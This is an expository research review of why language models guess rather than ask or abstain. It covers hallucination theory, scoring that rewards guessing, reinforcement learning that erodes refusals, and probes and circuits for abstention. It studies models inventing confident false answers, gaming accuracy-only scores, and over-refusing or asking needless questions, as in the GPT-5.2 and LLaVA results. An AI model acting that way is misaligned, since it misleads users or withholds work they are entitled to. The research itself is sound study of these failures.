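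Models that rarely ask give up some of this benefit. On 100 incomplete programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in 11% of runs and solved 79% of the tasks with or without the tool. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%. It also asked too much. A language model that judged the questions found unnecessary ones in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained any, so its higher score came at some cost to the user. (When a question is worth that cost is a separate problem.)

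An agent also has to ask the right question. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made 2,250 ambiguous programming tasks by removing the goal, removing technical requirements or replacing a precise term with a vague one. They told the agents to ask for clarification, so the test measures how good the agents' questions are and gives little evidence of whether they would have guessed without that instruction.

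Over a whole conversation, GPT5-Coder obtained 95.1% of the missing requirements, taking an average of 1.5 turns for each one obtained. Codex and Aider, two other tools based on GPT-5, obtained 74.8% and 39.6%. As in UnderSpecBench, the software around a model seems to affect the results a good deal.

In a separate experiment, GPT-4o had to write code without asking questions. It solved 89.0% of the clear problems but 8.9% of the ambiguous ones. Among the ambiguous problems, it solved 6.7% of those with vague terms (11 of 164), 9.8% of those with the goal missing (16 of 164) and 10.4% of those with requirements missing (17 of 164). These differences are too small to support a ranking, although Li, Wu and Chang conclude that vague terms are the hardest kind of ambiguity.

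Pu and colleagues provide some independent support for the idea. They found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" can do more harm than deleting it. The agent may ask about an obvious gap, but a vague phrase lets it carry on with whatever file it finds.

### Unrequested optimisation

None of these experiments measures premature optimisation in the programmer's sense, where a coding agent speeds up code that was already fast enough, adds an unneeded abstraction or reorganises code it was only asked to fix. Over-scope errors are related, because the agent does more than the task requires, but they involve operations on a system rather than the design of a program.

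The closest measurement is the length of the code in the split conversations. Laban and Hayashi compared only correct programs and found that those written over several turns averaged 850 characters, 27% more than the 668 for those written from a full instruction. Correct database queries were 14% longer. Laban and Hayashi attribute the extra length to earlier guesses that the model never removed. In the snowball example, the equivalent would be leaving in a rule for bad weather after the user has explained that the only problem is melting.

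However, the extra length might come from useful checks or clearer names rather than over-building, and the researchers did not examine what the extra characters were for. The models also had less reason to tidy up their code, because the conversation ended as soon as a program passed its tests.

Ordinary coding tests are bad at finding this fault, because a program with three needless layers of abstraction can pass them all. A direct test could give an agent a small bug to fix and count the changes that the fix did not require. A paired test would also need a second version of each task, in which the user asks for faster code and supplies measurements showing which function is slow.

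## How does training produce the habit of guessing?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different wrong titles for the computer scientist Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and three co-authors proposed a general explanation in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), and then in a *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that pretraining leaves a model unable to tell some facts from falsehoods, and that the usual tests then favour models that guess.

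### Facts without a pattern

The argument about pretraining concerns base models, which have had no post-training. It holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, we count that as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as a verdict of "error". They prove that

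$$\text{err}_{\text{writing}} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judging}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The two error rates are the share of the model's statements that are false and the share of the test it gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration, which here is the difference between the model's output and the real text in the share made up of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

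The proof covers the two mistakes a model can make on the test. If it puts a false statement above the cut-off, it writes that statement with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is at least twice the statement's share of the test. If it puts true statements below the cut-off, it rarely writes them. But a calibrated model must produce text from below the cut-off about as often as the real source does. Most of that text will be false, because false statements greatly outnumber true ones there.

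A model can learn to judge spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but nothing about a stranger's name distinguishes the right birthday from the 364 wrong dates. To estimate how often a model will face a birthday it has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing and is based on the facts seen exactly once.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times: 800 mentions concern 100 famous people, and the other 200 concern 200 people who each appear once. If we delete one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one for that person, in which case the remaining text would not include their birthday. So the next birthday that comes up also has about a 20% chance of being missing from the training text. A model that remembers every date it has read and guesses the rest will be wrong about 20% × 364/365 = 19.9% of the time.

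The once-seen facts are therefore a way of estimating how many facts are missing, and the model may well remember the once-seen ones themselves. The exact result for such facts is that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

$$s - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where s is the share of the N training examples that are the only one for their question, and w is the number of wrong answers to each question. For a perfectly calibrated model with s = 20% and w = 364, this gives 18.0% if there are 100 million examples but only 7.7% if there are a million, so the guarantee is strong only for large amounts of data.

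A model could avoid all these errors by replying "I don't know". But if the training text usually gives a date, a model that usually declines is no longer calibrated. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a finished assistant has to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues say that a good assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

Kalai and colleagues' account explains invented book and article references less well. Most references appear in several places, so few are facts that a model saw only once in training, yet models have often made them up. They suggest that the cause is poor modelling, as when a model miscounts the letters in a word because it processes text as tokens. They may be right, but then the share of facts seen only once is a poor guide to one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

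### Tests of the theory

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theory predicts an increase, but its size is harder to check because miscalibration also rose, and the theory subtracts it. The exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns treat the formula only as a qualitative guide.

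They also fine-tuned small language models on made-up biographies and deliberately made them miscalibrated. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, the hallucination rate of the model T5-Small fell by about 40%, with no loss of accuracy on direct questions. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. So miscalibration can help, but not reliably. (The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, who are evidently Kalai and his co-author Santosh Vempala.)

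The main problem for today's largest models may be recalling facts they have stored, rather than lacking them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. Leading models had stored nearly as many of the rare facts as of the popular ones, but were much worse at recalling the rare ones directly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because other websites may repeat the facts on a little-read Wikipedia page, so the model may have seen them many times. But it suggests that many errors about obscure subjects have a cause the theorem leaves out, since a model that has stored a birthday but fails to recall it has information that distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

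### Why wrong answers look typical

When a model is unsure, the frequency of words and tasks in its training text affects which answer it gives. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) showed this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The decoding method is the same for every shift, but GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common online because 1 is the obvious textbook example and Julius Caesar used 3, while a shift of 2 is rare.

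GPT-4 also decoded likely messages more accurately than unlikely ones. With a shift of 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers, it decoded 51% of messages that were likely English sentences but only 13% of those that were unlikely strings of words. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), gives an example in which the correct decoding was that names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted".

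McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which also applied to the altered riddles. In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the letters alone should determine the answer. But if the model decodes them imperfectly, the probability of the output as ordinary text also affects the answer. Suppose the correct word is "chanted" and the model's decoding favours it by 20 to 1, but "changed" is 100 times as likely in that sentence. The odds are then 5 to 1 for "changed". If better decoding favours "chanted" by 1,000 to 1, the odds become 10 to 1 for "chanted".

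This helps to explain what changed with reasoning models. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. It made acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), a rare task on which earlier models had done much worse. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks also returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Written reasoning seems to have improved the decoding and so reduced the influence of typical text on the answer.

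The cipher scores are now out of date, but models from 2026 show a similar effect on the altered riddles and retold probability paradoxes. These models do far better than GPT-4 did, but are still more accurate on the familiar version of a problem. Frequency explains why a wrong answer looks so typical, but not why the model answers when it could decline.

### Memorised labels against the rule in the prompt

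A prompt may also contain a rule that differs from an association the model learned from its training text. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, studied which of the two a model follows at different stages of pretraining. They used OLMo 3 and Apertus, two open model families whose developers published many copies saved during pretraining.

In one test, the prompt shows dozens of reviews with the labels swapped, so that "a great movie" is labelled "Negative". To follow this rule, the model must label the next favourable review "Negative" too, although its training data suggests "Positive". The largest OLMo 3 model repeatedly switched between the swapped labels and the memorised ones as its training continued. On one set of film reviews, small models kept to the memorised labels throughout training.

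In another test, the prompt starts with a few sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model then has to work out a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. The largest OLMo 3 model got 81% of these final sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining.

Random variation between neighbouring copies doesn't explain this, because one further training step hardly changed the results. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general solutions compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training data can determine which one the model uses. In a small experiment, they made the model settle on either kind of solution by choosing the data, which supports the claim about recent data more than the claim about limited space.

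Wen and colleagues call the behaviour "mode-hopping", but it doesn't seem to be controlled by a single switch. A copy that followed the rule on one dataset often failed to do so on another, and the correlations between datasets were mostly low. The tests used base models, so they don't show that a finished assistant behaves this way. There is some evidence that the differences between copies survive later training. Wen and colleagues took one copy that did well on their tests and one that did badly, gave both the same maths training, and found that they scored 36.3% and 29.8% respectively on a set of hard science questions. If this holds for more than a few copies, a developer who looks only at benchmark scores could unknowingly start post-training from a model unusually prone to completing patterns.

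### Scores that favour guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the most widely used tests discourage developers from doing this. Accuracy scoring, like the rewards of 1 and 0 in reinforcement learning, gives no points for "I don't know". An answer with probability c of being right earns c points on average, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it may still score "I don't know" lower than an answer with factual errors.

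They show the effect with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the lower two rows of the table, the prompt adds that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
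| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9, so it had usually been right to decline.

The traditional remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and abstaining earns 0, the expected score for answering is

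$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% confident should then abstain, because answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. At 90% confidence, it should answer, since the average is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

Some tests already penalise errors. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that subtracts one point for each error, as Artificial Analysis does for AA-Omniscience. This corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5, so a model should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The threshold should be lower for a pub quiz and much higher for a question about a drug dose.

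### Stating the rule in the question

No single penalty for errors suits every use, so Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, in which the prompt includes the rule for scoring errors and abstentions. Testers can then ask the same question with different penalties, and a good model should abstain more often as the penalty rises. A test that deducts points for errors has an open rubric only if the prompt includes the scoring rule.

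They tried this with four leading models and a simple way of reducing hallucination. The model answers the question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table gives the average scores per question on SimpleQA without and with this check.

| | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
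| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises its net score, so whether a developer would adopt it depends on which measure they care about.

But the middle column shows that the penalty alone reverses the incentive, whether or not the prompt states it. Kalai and colleagues reply that under an open rubric the check also helps when errors are not penalised, but in that case they used a different procedure, which picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. Stating the penalty in the prompt did, by itself, raise GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, as the first number in each cell of the last two columns shows.

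Stating the rule also reveals overconfidence. When the prompt included a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed tests are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a model how confident it must be. A model could learn to obey stated penalties and still guess when the user mentions none. Their scheme also classifies every reply as correct, wrong or abstaining, with no category for a hedged answer such as "I think it's 1912, but check".

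Developers plausibly choose training methods that raise benchmark scores, but the *Nature* paper doesn't test whether this is what makes models guess, and that is the larger gap in the argument. Developers face much the same benchmarks, yet recent hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience range from 4% for one Gemini model to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These incentives may explain why guessing is common, but not why some models guess so much less than others.

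### Training on problems that always have an answer

In reinforcement learning, scoring affects the model directly because the score is the training signal. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every problem had an answer, and they instructed the model in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. On unanswerable word problems, the share that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused fell from 30% before training to 8% afterwards. The other models' refusal rates also fell to almost nothing. The drop that Kirichenko and colleagues saw in Tülu after reinforcement learning fits this result.

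Since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already answered 70% of the unanswerable problems, this training made an existing habit worse and did not create it.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made by deleting a condition or making it vague, and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. The table shows the models' refusal rates on two sets of unanswerable questions and their accuracy on two sets of answerable ones, after ordinary training and after training with this mixture.

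| | Refuses: maths | Refuses: factual | Accuracy: school maths | Accuracy: competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

A short calculation shows why a small share can be enough. Let b be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, judging by whatever signs the model can detect, and let a be its chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. Refusing earns b on average and answering earns (1 − b)a, so refusing pays when

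$$b > \frac{a}{1+a}$$

With a = 0.5, the model should refuse if b is above one third. If the training set contains no unanswerable problems, b is always 0 and the model gains nothing by refusing. If 10% of the problems are unanswerable, a model that refused everything would get an average reward of 0.1 per problem, while one that answered everything would get 0.45. The mixture therefore favours refusal only if the model can detect that something is wrong with a particular problem.

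The smallest model learned almost nothing about refusing when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable. At 30%, it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions and kept its average accuracy. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that a model sometimes gives, so a model that almost never refuses may need to see many more unanswerable problems before it produces refusals that can be rewarded. When half the training problems were unanswerable, however, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

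Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, citing the refusal rates on factual questions such as where all aliens live. Testing that conclusion also requires answerable factual questions, but they measured accuracy only on maths. A model that had learned to refuse nearly every factual question would also have scored 99%. They also don't report how often the models refused answerable maths problems, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy was over-refusal. Some over-refusal would not be surprising, because about 13% of the "unanswerable" problems in a sample they checked were faulty, and some of those probably had answers.

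The mixture also leaves the model with a reason to guess when a problem is answerable but too hard for it, because even a 5% chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. A model trained this way might ask for the dog's weight but still make up the title of a dissertation. To discourage that kind of guess, the reward would also have to be lower for a wrong answer than for no answer.

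## What happens inside a model when it answers instead of abstaining?

When a model makes up a dog's weight, it may have no signal that the weight is missing, or it may have one that affects the reply too little. The reply alone doesn't show which fault caused it, and the two probably need different remedies, so researchers have looked for the signal inside the network.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Attention heads and MLPs in each layer add to these numbers. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLPs transform each token's list separately. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last token's final list.

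A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a question is answerable. They usually report its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

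To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution and see how the output changes. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model writes. A common choice is the difference between the average activations on two kinds of question:

$$d = \bar h_{\text{unanswerable}} - \bar h_{\text{answerable}}, \qquad h \to h + \alpha d$$

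Here h is the list of activations and α sets the strength. If adding d makes the model abstain more often, and adding a random direction of the same size does not, then d affects abstention.

### Copying a pattern from the prompt

The best understood mechanism of literal pattern completion is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", which a model can continue in three steps:

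1. An attention head in an early layer copies into each token some information about the token before it. The activations for "sat" then record that it followed "cat".
2. At the second "cat", an attention head in a later layer matches the current token against those records and picks out "sat". This second head is the induction head.
3. The induction head raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

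Induction heads generally make B more likely after A if B followed A earlier in the text, whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help.

They also proposed that a looser version of the rule, in which the tokens only have to be similar, accounts for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. In small models, ablating the induction heads greatly reduced this advantage. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the advantage appeared at the same point in training.

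*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) limits this claim. The researchers gave 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, ten worked examples of a task and asked for the next answer. Accuracy depended mainly on "function vector" heads, whose output represents the task (for example, naming a country's capital). In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy little more than ablating random heads, if the main function vector heads were left intact. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads usually mattered more, so the two sets of results are compatible. Some function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

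Induction heads don't explain why a model gives the old answer to an altered riddle. They copy from the prompt, and a prompt about a cowboy who leaves on Monday doesn't mention a horse called Friday, so that answer has to come from the model's weights. Something like a function vector for "solve this riddle" might retrieve it, but Yin and Steinhardt tested only tasks defined by examples in the prompt. Induction heads could matter more in long conversations, where the model's own early draft is part of the text they can copy.

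### A default that familiar names switch off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. They broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as sports or unfamiliar names. The model wrote "Pickleball" when it only had to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", but when responding as an assistant, it said it couldn't find a record of him.

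The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for known names and answers suppress them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive, and the model answers "Basketball".

To test this account, the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

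A half-familiar name can cause the same error without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some features for known names were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The features had responded to a familiar name, although the model didn't have the fact the user wanted.

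This account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit also explains some kinds of guessing better than others. The question about the dog's prednisone contains no unfamiliar name, so this circuit would not obviously make the model abstain.

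### Impossible questions in maths and code

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studies questions that break a formal rule. One was to find cot(−540°), which is undefined because cotangent is cosine divided by sine and sin(−540°) is 0. Another was to give the result of the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")`, which produces an error because numbers have no `startswith` method. Models sometimes answered 0 to the first and "True" to the second.

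Du and Hu compared models' activations for impossible questions and similar answerable ones, before the models had written anything. They removed the main ways answerable questions vary, such as topic and format, from the activations, then took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question. The resulting direction separated the two kinds with an average AUROC of 0.939 across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. It worked equally well in six models that had only been pretrained, so post-training doesn't seem to create this difference.

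They then measured how closely this direction matches two others, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average cosine was only 0.087 with the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which earlier work had shown to control safety refusals. It was 0.40 with a direction that separates the impossible questions a model recognised as invalid in its reply from those it simply answered.

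Du and Hu conclude that the models represent impossibility but don't use that information to abstain. The second comparison supports this better than the first, because a harmful request and an undefined cotangent have little in common and there was little reason to expect the same direction to handle both. A cosine of 0.40 is a substantial overlap, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. But with that much overlap, a model could still represent impossibility and answer anyway.

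Steering tests whether the direction affects the reply. Du and Hu added the direction while models answered valid questions, and subtracted it on impossible questions that the models had already recognised as invalid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often this reversed the model's behaviour than steering with a random direction did.

| Model | Maths, added | Maths, subtracted | Code, added | Code, subtracted |
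|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | under 30 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | under 30 | under 30 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | under 30 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

The direction therefore affects what these models write, though less reliably in maths. Some of the samples are small (Mistral-7B's 44 points come from 27 replies), and language models helped to label the results.

This experiment also doesn't directly test the failure it is meant to explain. It makes models reject valid questions, or answer impossible ones they had rejected. The most direct test would add the direction on impossible questions that a model had answered, and check whether the model then rejected them. Du and Hu did measure reductions in invented answers across 16 models, but they used a cruder automatic marker and don't base claims about individual models on it.

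Their results are also weaker when information is missing. The models rarely abstained on questions about a passage that lacked the answer, so there was almost nothing to reverse by subtracting the direction, and adding it had only a modest effect (4 to 24 points). *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models* (2025) had more success controlling abstention on such questions by adding or removing a direction in two open models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) did the same for ambiguous questions, gaps in the model's knowledge and requests that conflict with human values. It found that the three directions partly overlap, so abstention and safety refusal may be less separate than Du and Hu's figure of 0.087 suggests. That figure rises to 0.24 without the step that removes what answerable questions share.

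### How the decision tips towards answering

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components behind the decision in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their questions either had no known answer or came with documents that might lack the answer. They used a score like the one for "walk" and "drive" in the car wash experiment:

$$\Delta = \ln p(\text{likeliest first token of an answer}) - \ln p(\text{likeliest first token of an abstention})$$

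A positive score favours answering, and its sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. The score was lower on average for unanswerable questions, but still positive for 11% to 41% of them, depending on the model.

Because each component adds to the activations, the researchers could estimate each one's contribution to the score. A median of 5% of components seemed to matter. Those that favour answering were generally in earlier layers, while those that favour abstention came later and were often too weak to reverse the score. This seems opposite to the Anthropic result, where abstention is the default. The two findings may be compatible, since the Anthropic result describes which features are active without a familiar name and this one describes the order in which components act, but the models and questions also differ.

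The researchers then amplified each group of components up to threefold. The last column gives the selectivity of the abstentions, calculated from the other two columns.

| | Answers an unanswerable question | Declines an answerable one | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.6% | 32.0% | 0.384 |
| Abstention components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% | 0.388 |
| Answering components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% | 0.372 |

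Amplifying the components changed how often the models answered, but had little effect on how well they distinguished the two kinds of question.

Ablating components that favour answering turned 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although removing them should have made abstaining more common. It also made the score worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components seem to help distinguish the two kinds of question, so "answering components" is too simple a name for them.

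A small classifier given the components' separate contributions was correct in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the score. This suggests that the contributions contain useful information that is lost when the model adds them together.

### What a probe may really be detecting

A classifier of this kind can also succeed by detecting differences in wording. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) checked for this by training a second classifier only on which words each question contained. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on KUQ, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions that Nguyen and colleagues also used. The two types of question come from different sources, so a probe could separate them by style.

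The evidence is better for maths problems with missing information. Some of the problems Kamiński and colleagues used come in nearly identical pairs, and the word-based classifier fails on these. Probes trained on one set of maths problems still worked on another, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 across six open models. Probes trained on questions with no known answer were close to chance on the paired maths problems. It is unclear whether models represent the two kinds of unanswerability separately, because the difference shrank in some models when the researchers controlled for wording.

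Probes trained on single questions did worse on conversations in which users revealed a task one piece at a time. In 74% to 98% of these conversations, the probes indicated one or two turns too early that there was enough information. Probes trained on the conversations did much better, but no better than the word-based classifier. These results therefore give little evidence that a model that answers too early in a conversation has an unused internal signal that it should wait.

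Claims about the size of the gap between signal and behaviour also need care. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's replies flagged only 45.1% of the hazards, and calls the difference a 53-point gap. But AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above benign ones, and the 45.1% is a detection rate, so subtracting one from the other is not meaningful. A fair comparison would set the probe's cut-off so that it gives as many false alarms as the model's replies do, then compare detection rates.

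*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trains separate probes for whether a maths problem is solvable and whether the model will say it is. Both probes worked, and the one predicting what the model will say was more accurate in every model. For reasoning models, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that signs that a question is unanswerable can appear during the reasoning even when the model goes on to answer. This is an internal counterpart of the detection-to-abstention gap.

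### Is the answer settled before the reasoning?

If a model settles on an answer before it reasons, its reasoning may only justify that answer. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, looked for this in Qwen3-8B with the car wash question. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. The structured instructions that had helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Jo's earlier experiment led Qwen3-8B to recommend walking every time.

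Jo then used an "activation oracle", a language model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. The 15 include five of the six runs that ended in "drive", so the model may favour walking at first and occasionally switch late.

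The method is very sensitive to how the question is worded. Jo tested the oracle on activations from the recommendation itself, where the answer should have been easy to identify. It identified "walk" in only 2 of 16 runs when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", but in 11 of 16 when asked whether the model would say walk or drive.

The unrelated text is also a weak comparison, because any discussion of a 100-metre trip might make the oracle answer "walk". Jo found that nearby words did not fully explain the readings. A stronger control would use a similar question to which the model reliably answers "drive". The study covers one model and one question and includes no intervention.

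In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the model's own probabilities instead of a separate oracle. They asked Qwen3-4B simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it show brief working before giving its verdict. At each token before the verdict, they computed δ, which scores "yes" against "no" in the same way that the earlier score compared "walk" with "drive".

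The model counted as committed from the first point where it gave its eventual answer a probability of at least 88% relative to the alternative and kept favouring that answer until the verdict. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, though the gap was shorter in a stricter repeat of the experiment.

A model that settles on an answer before giving its verdict isn't necessarily settling too early, since it may have finished the sum and still have to write the rest of the required reply. The case that looks most premature is a task that asks whether one sum is larger than another. The model settled about 31 tokens before a verdict that came at around token 37, so it had written very little. It was also less accurate on this task, at 84%. But in the eight wrong answers where the researchers could identify when the model settled, it did so only about 19 tokens before the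 verdict, later than average. Settling early therefore doesn't seem to explain the errors.

When Zhang and colleagues steered the activations, δ moved slightly but the final answers did not reliably change. Jo describes stronger evidence from Cox and colleagues, who could usually predict the final answer from activations just before the chain of thought began. Steering at that stage reversed the answer in more than half of cases, so an early preference can influence the answer. That preference isn't necessarily premature, because a model may be able to solve an easy question before it writes anything.

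## How much can be done without retraining the model?

Even when a company keeps a model's weights private, users can change the prompt or discard answers that look unreliable. With an open-weight model, they can also change the activations while the model generates text. None of these methods alters the weights, so they are easy to try and undo.

### Prompts

Telling a model that it may hold back can help a lot, as it did with random number series and defective medical questions. But the medical safety prompt also made Grok 3 less accurate on intact questions, and prompts about unstated conditions seldom improved selectivity. When instructions were split across a conversation, rewriting the conversation as a single request recovered more than half of the lost performance.

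The drawbacks of telling a model to abstain depend heavily on the model and the questions. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) told two small models, LLaVA 1.6 for questions about pictures and Qwen3.5-2B for text questions, to refuse if the evidence was insufficient.

| | Correct on answerable | Abstains on unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, pictures | 37.5% → 6.1% | 33.2% → 93.8% |
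| Qwen3.5-2B, maths | 71.3% → 67.5% | 71.0% → 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, facts spread over several passages | 48.3% → 36.0% | 83.3% → 90.9% |

For Qwen on maths, this is a reasonable trade. LLaVA simply stopped answering.

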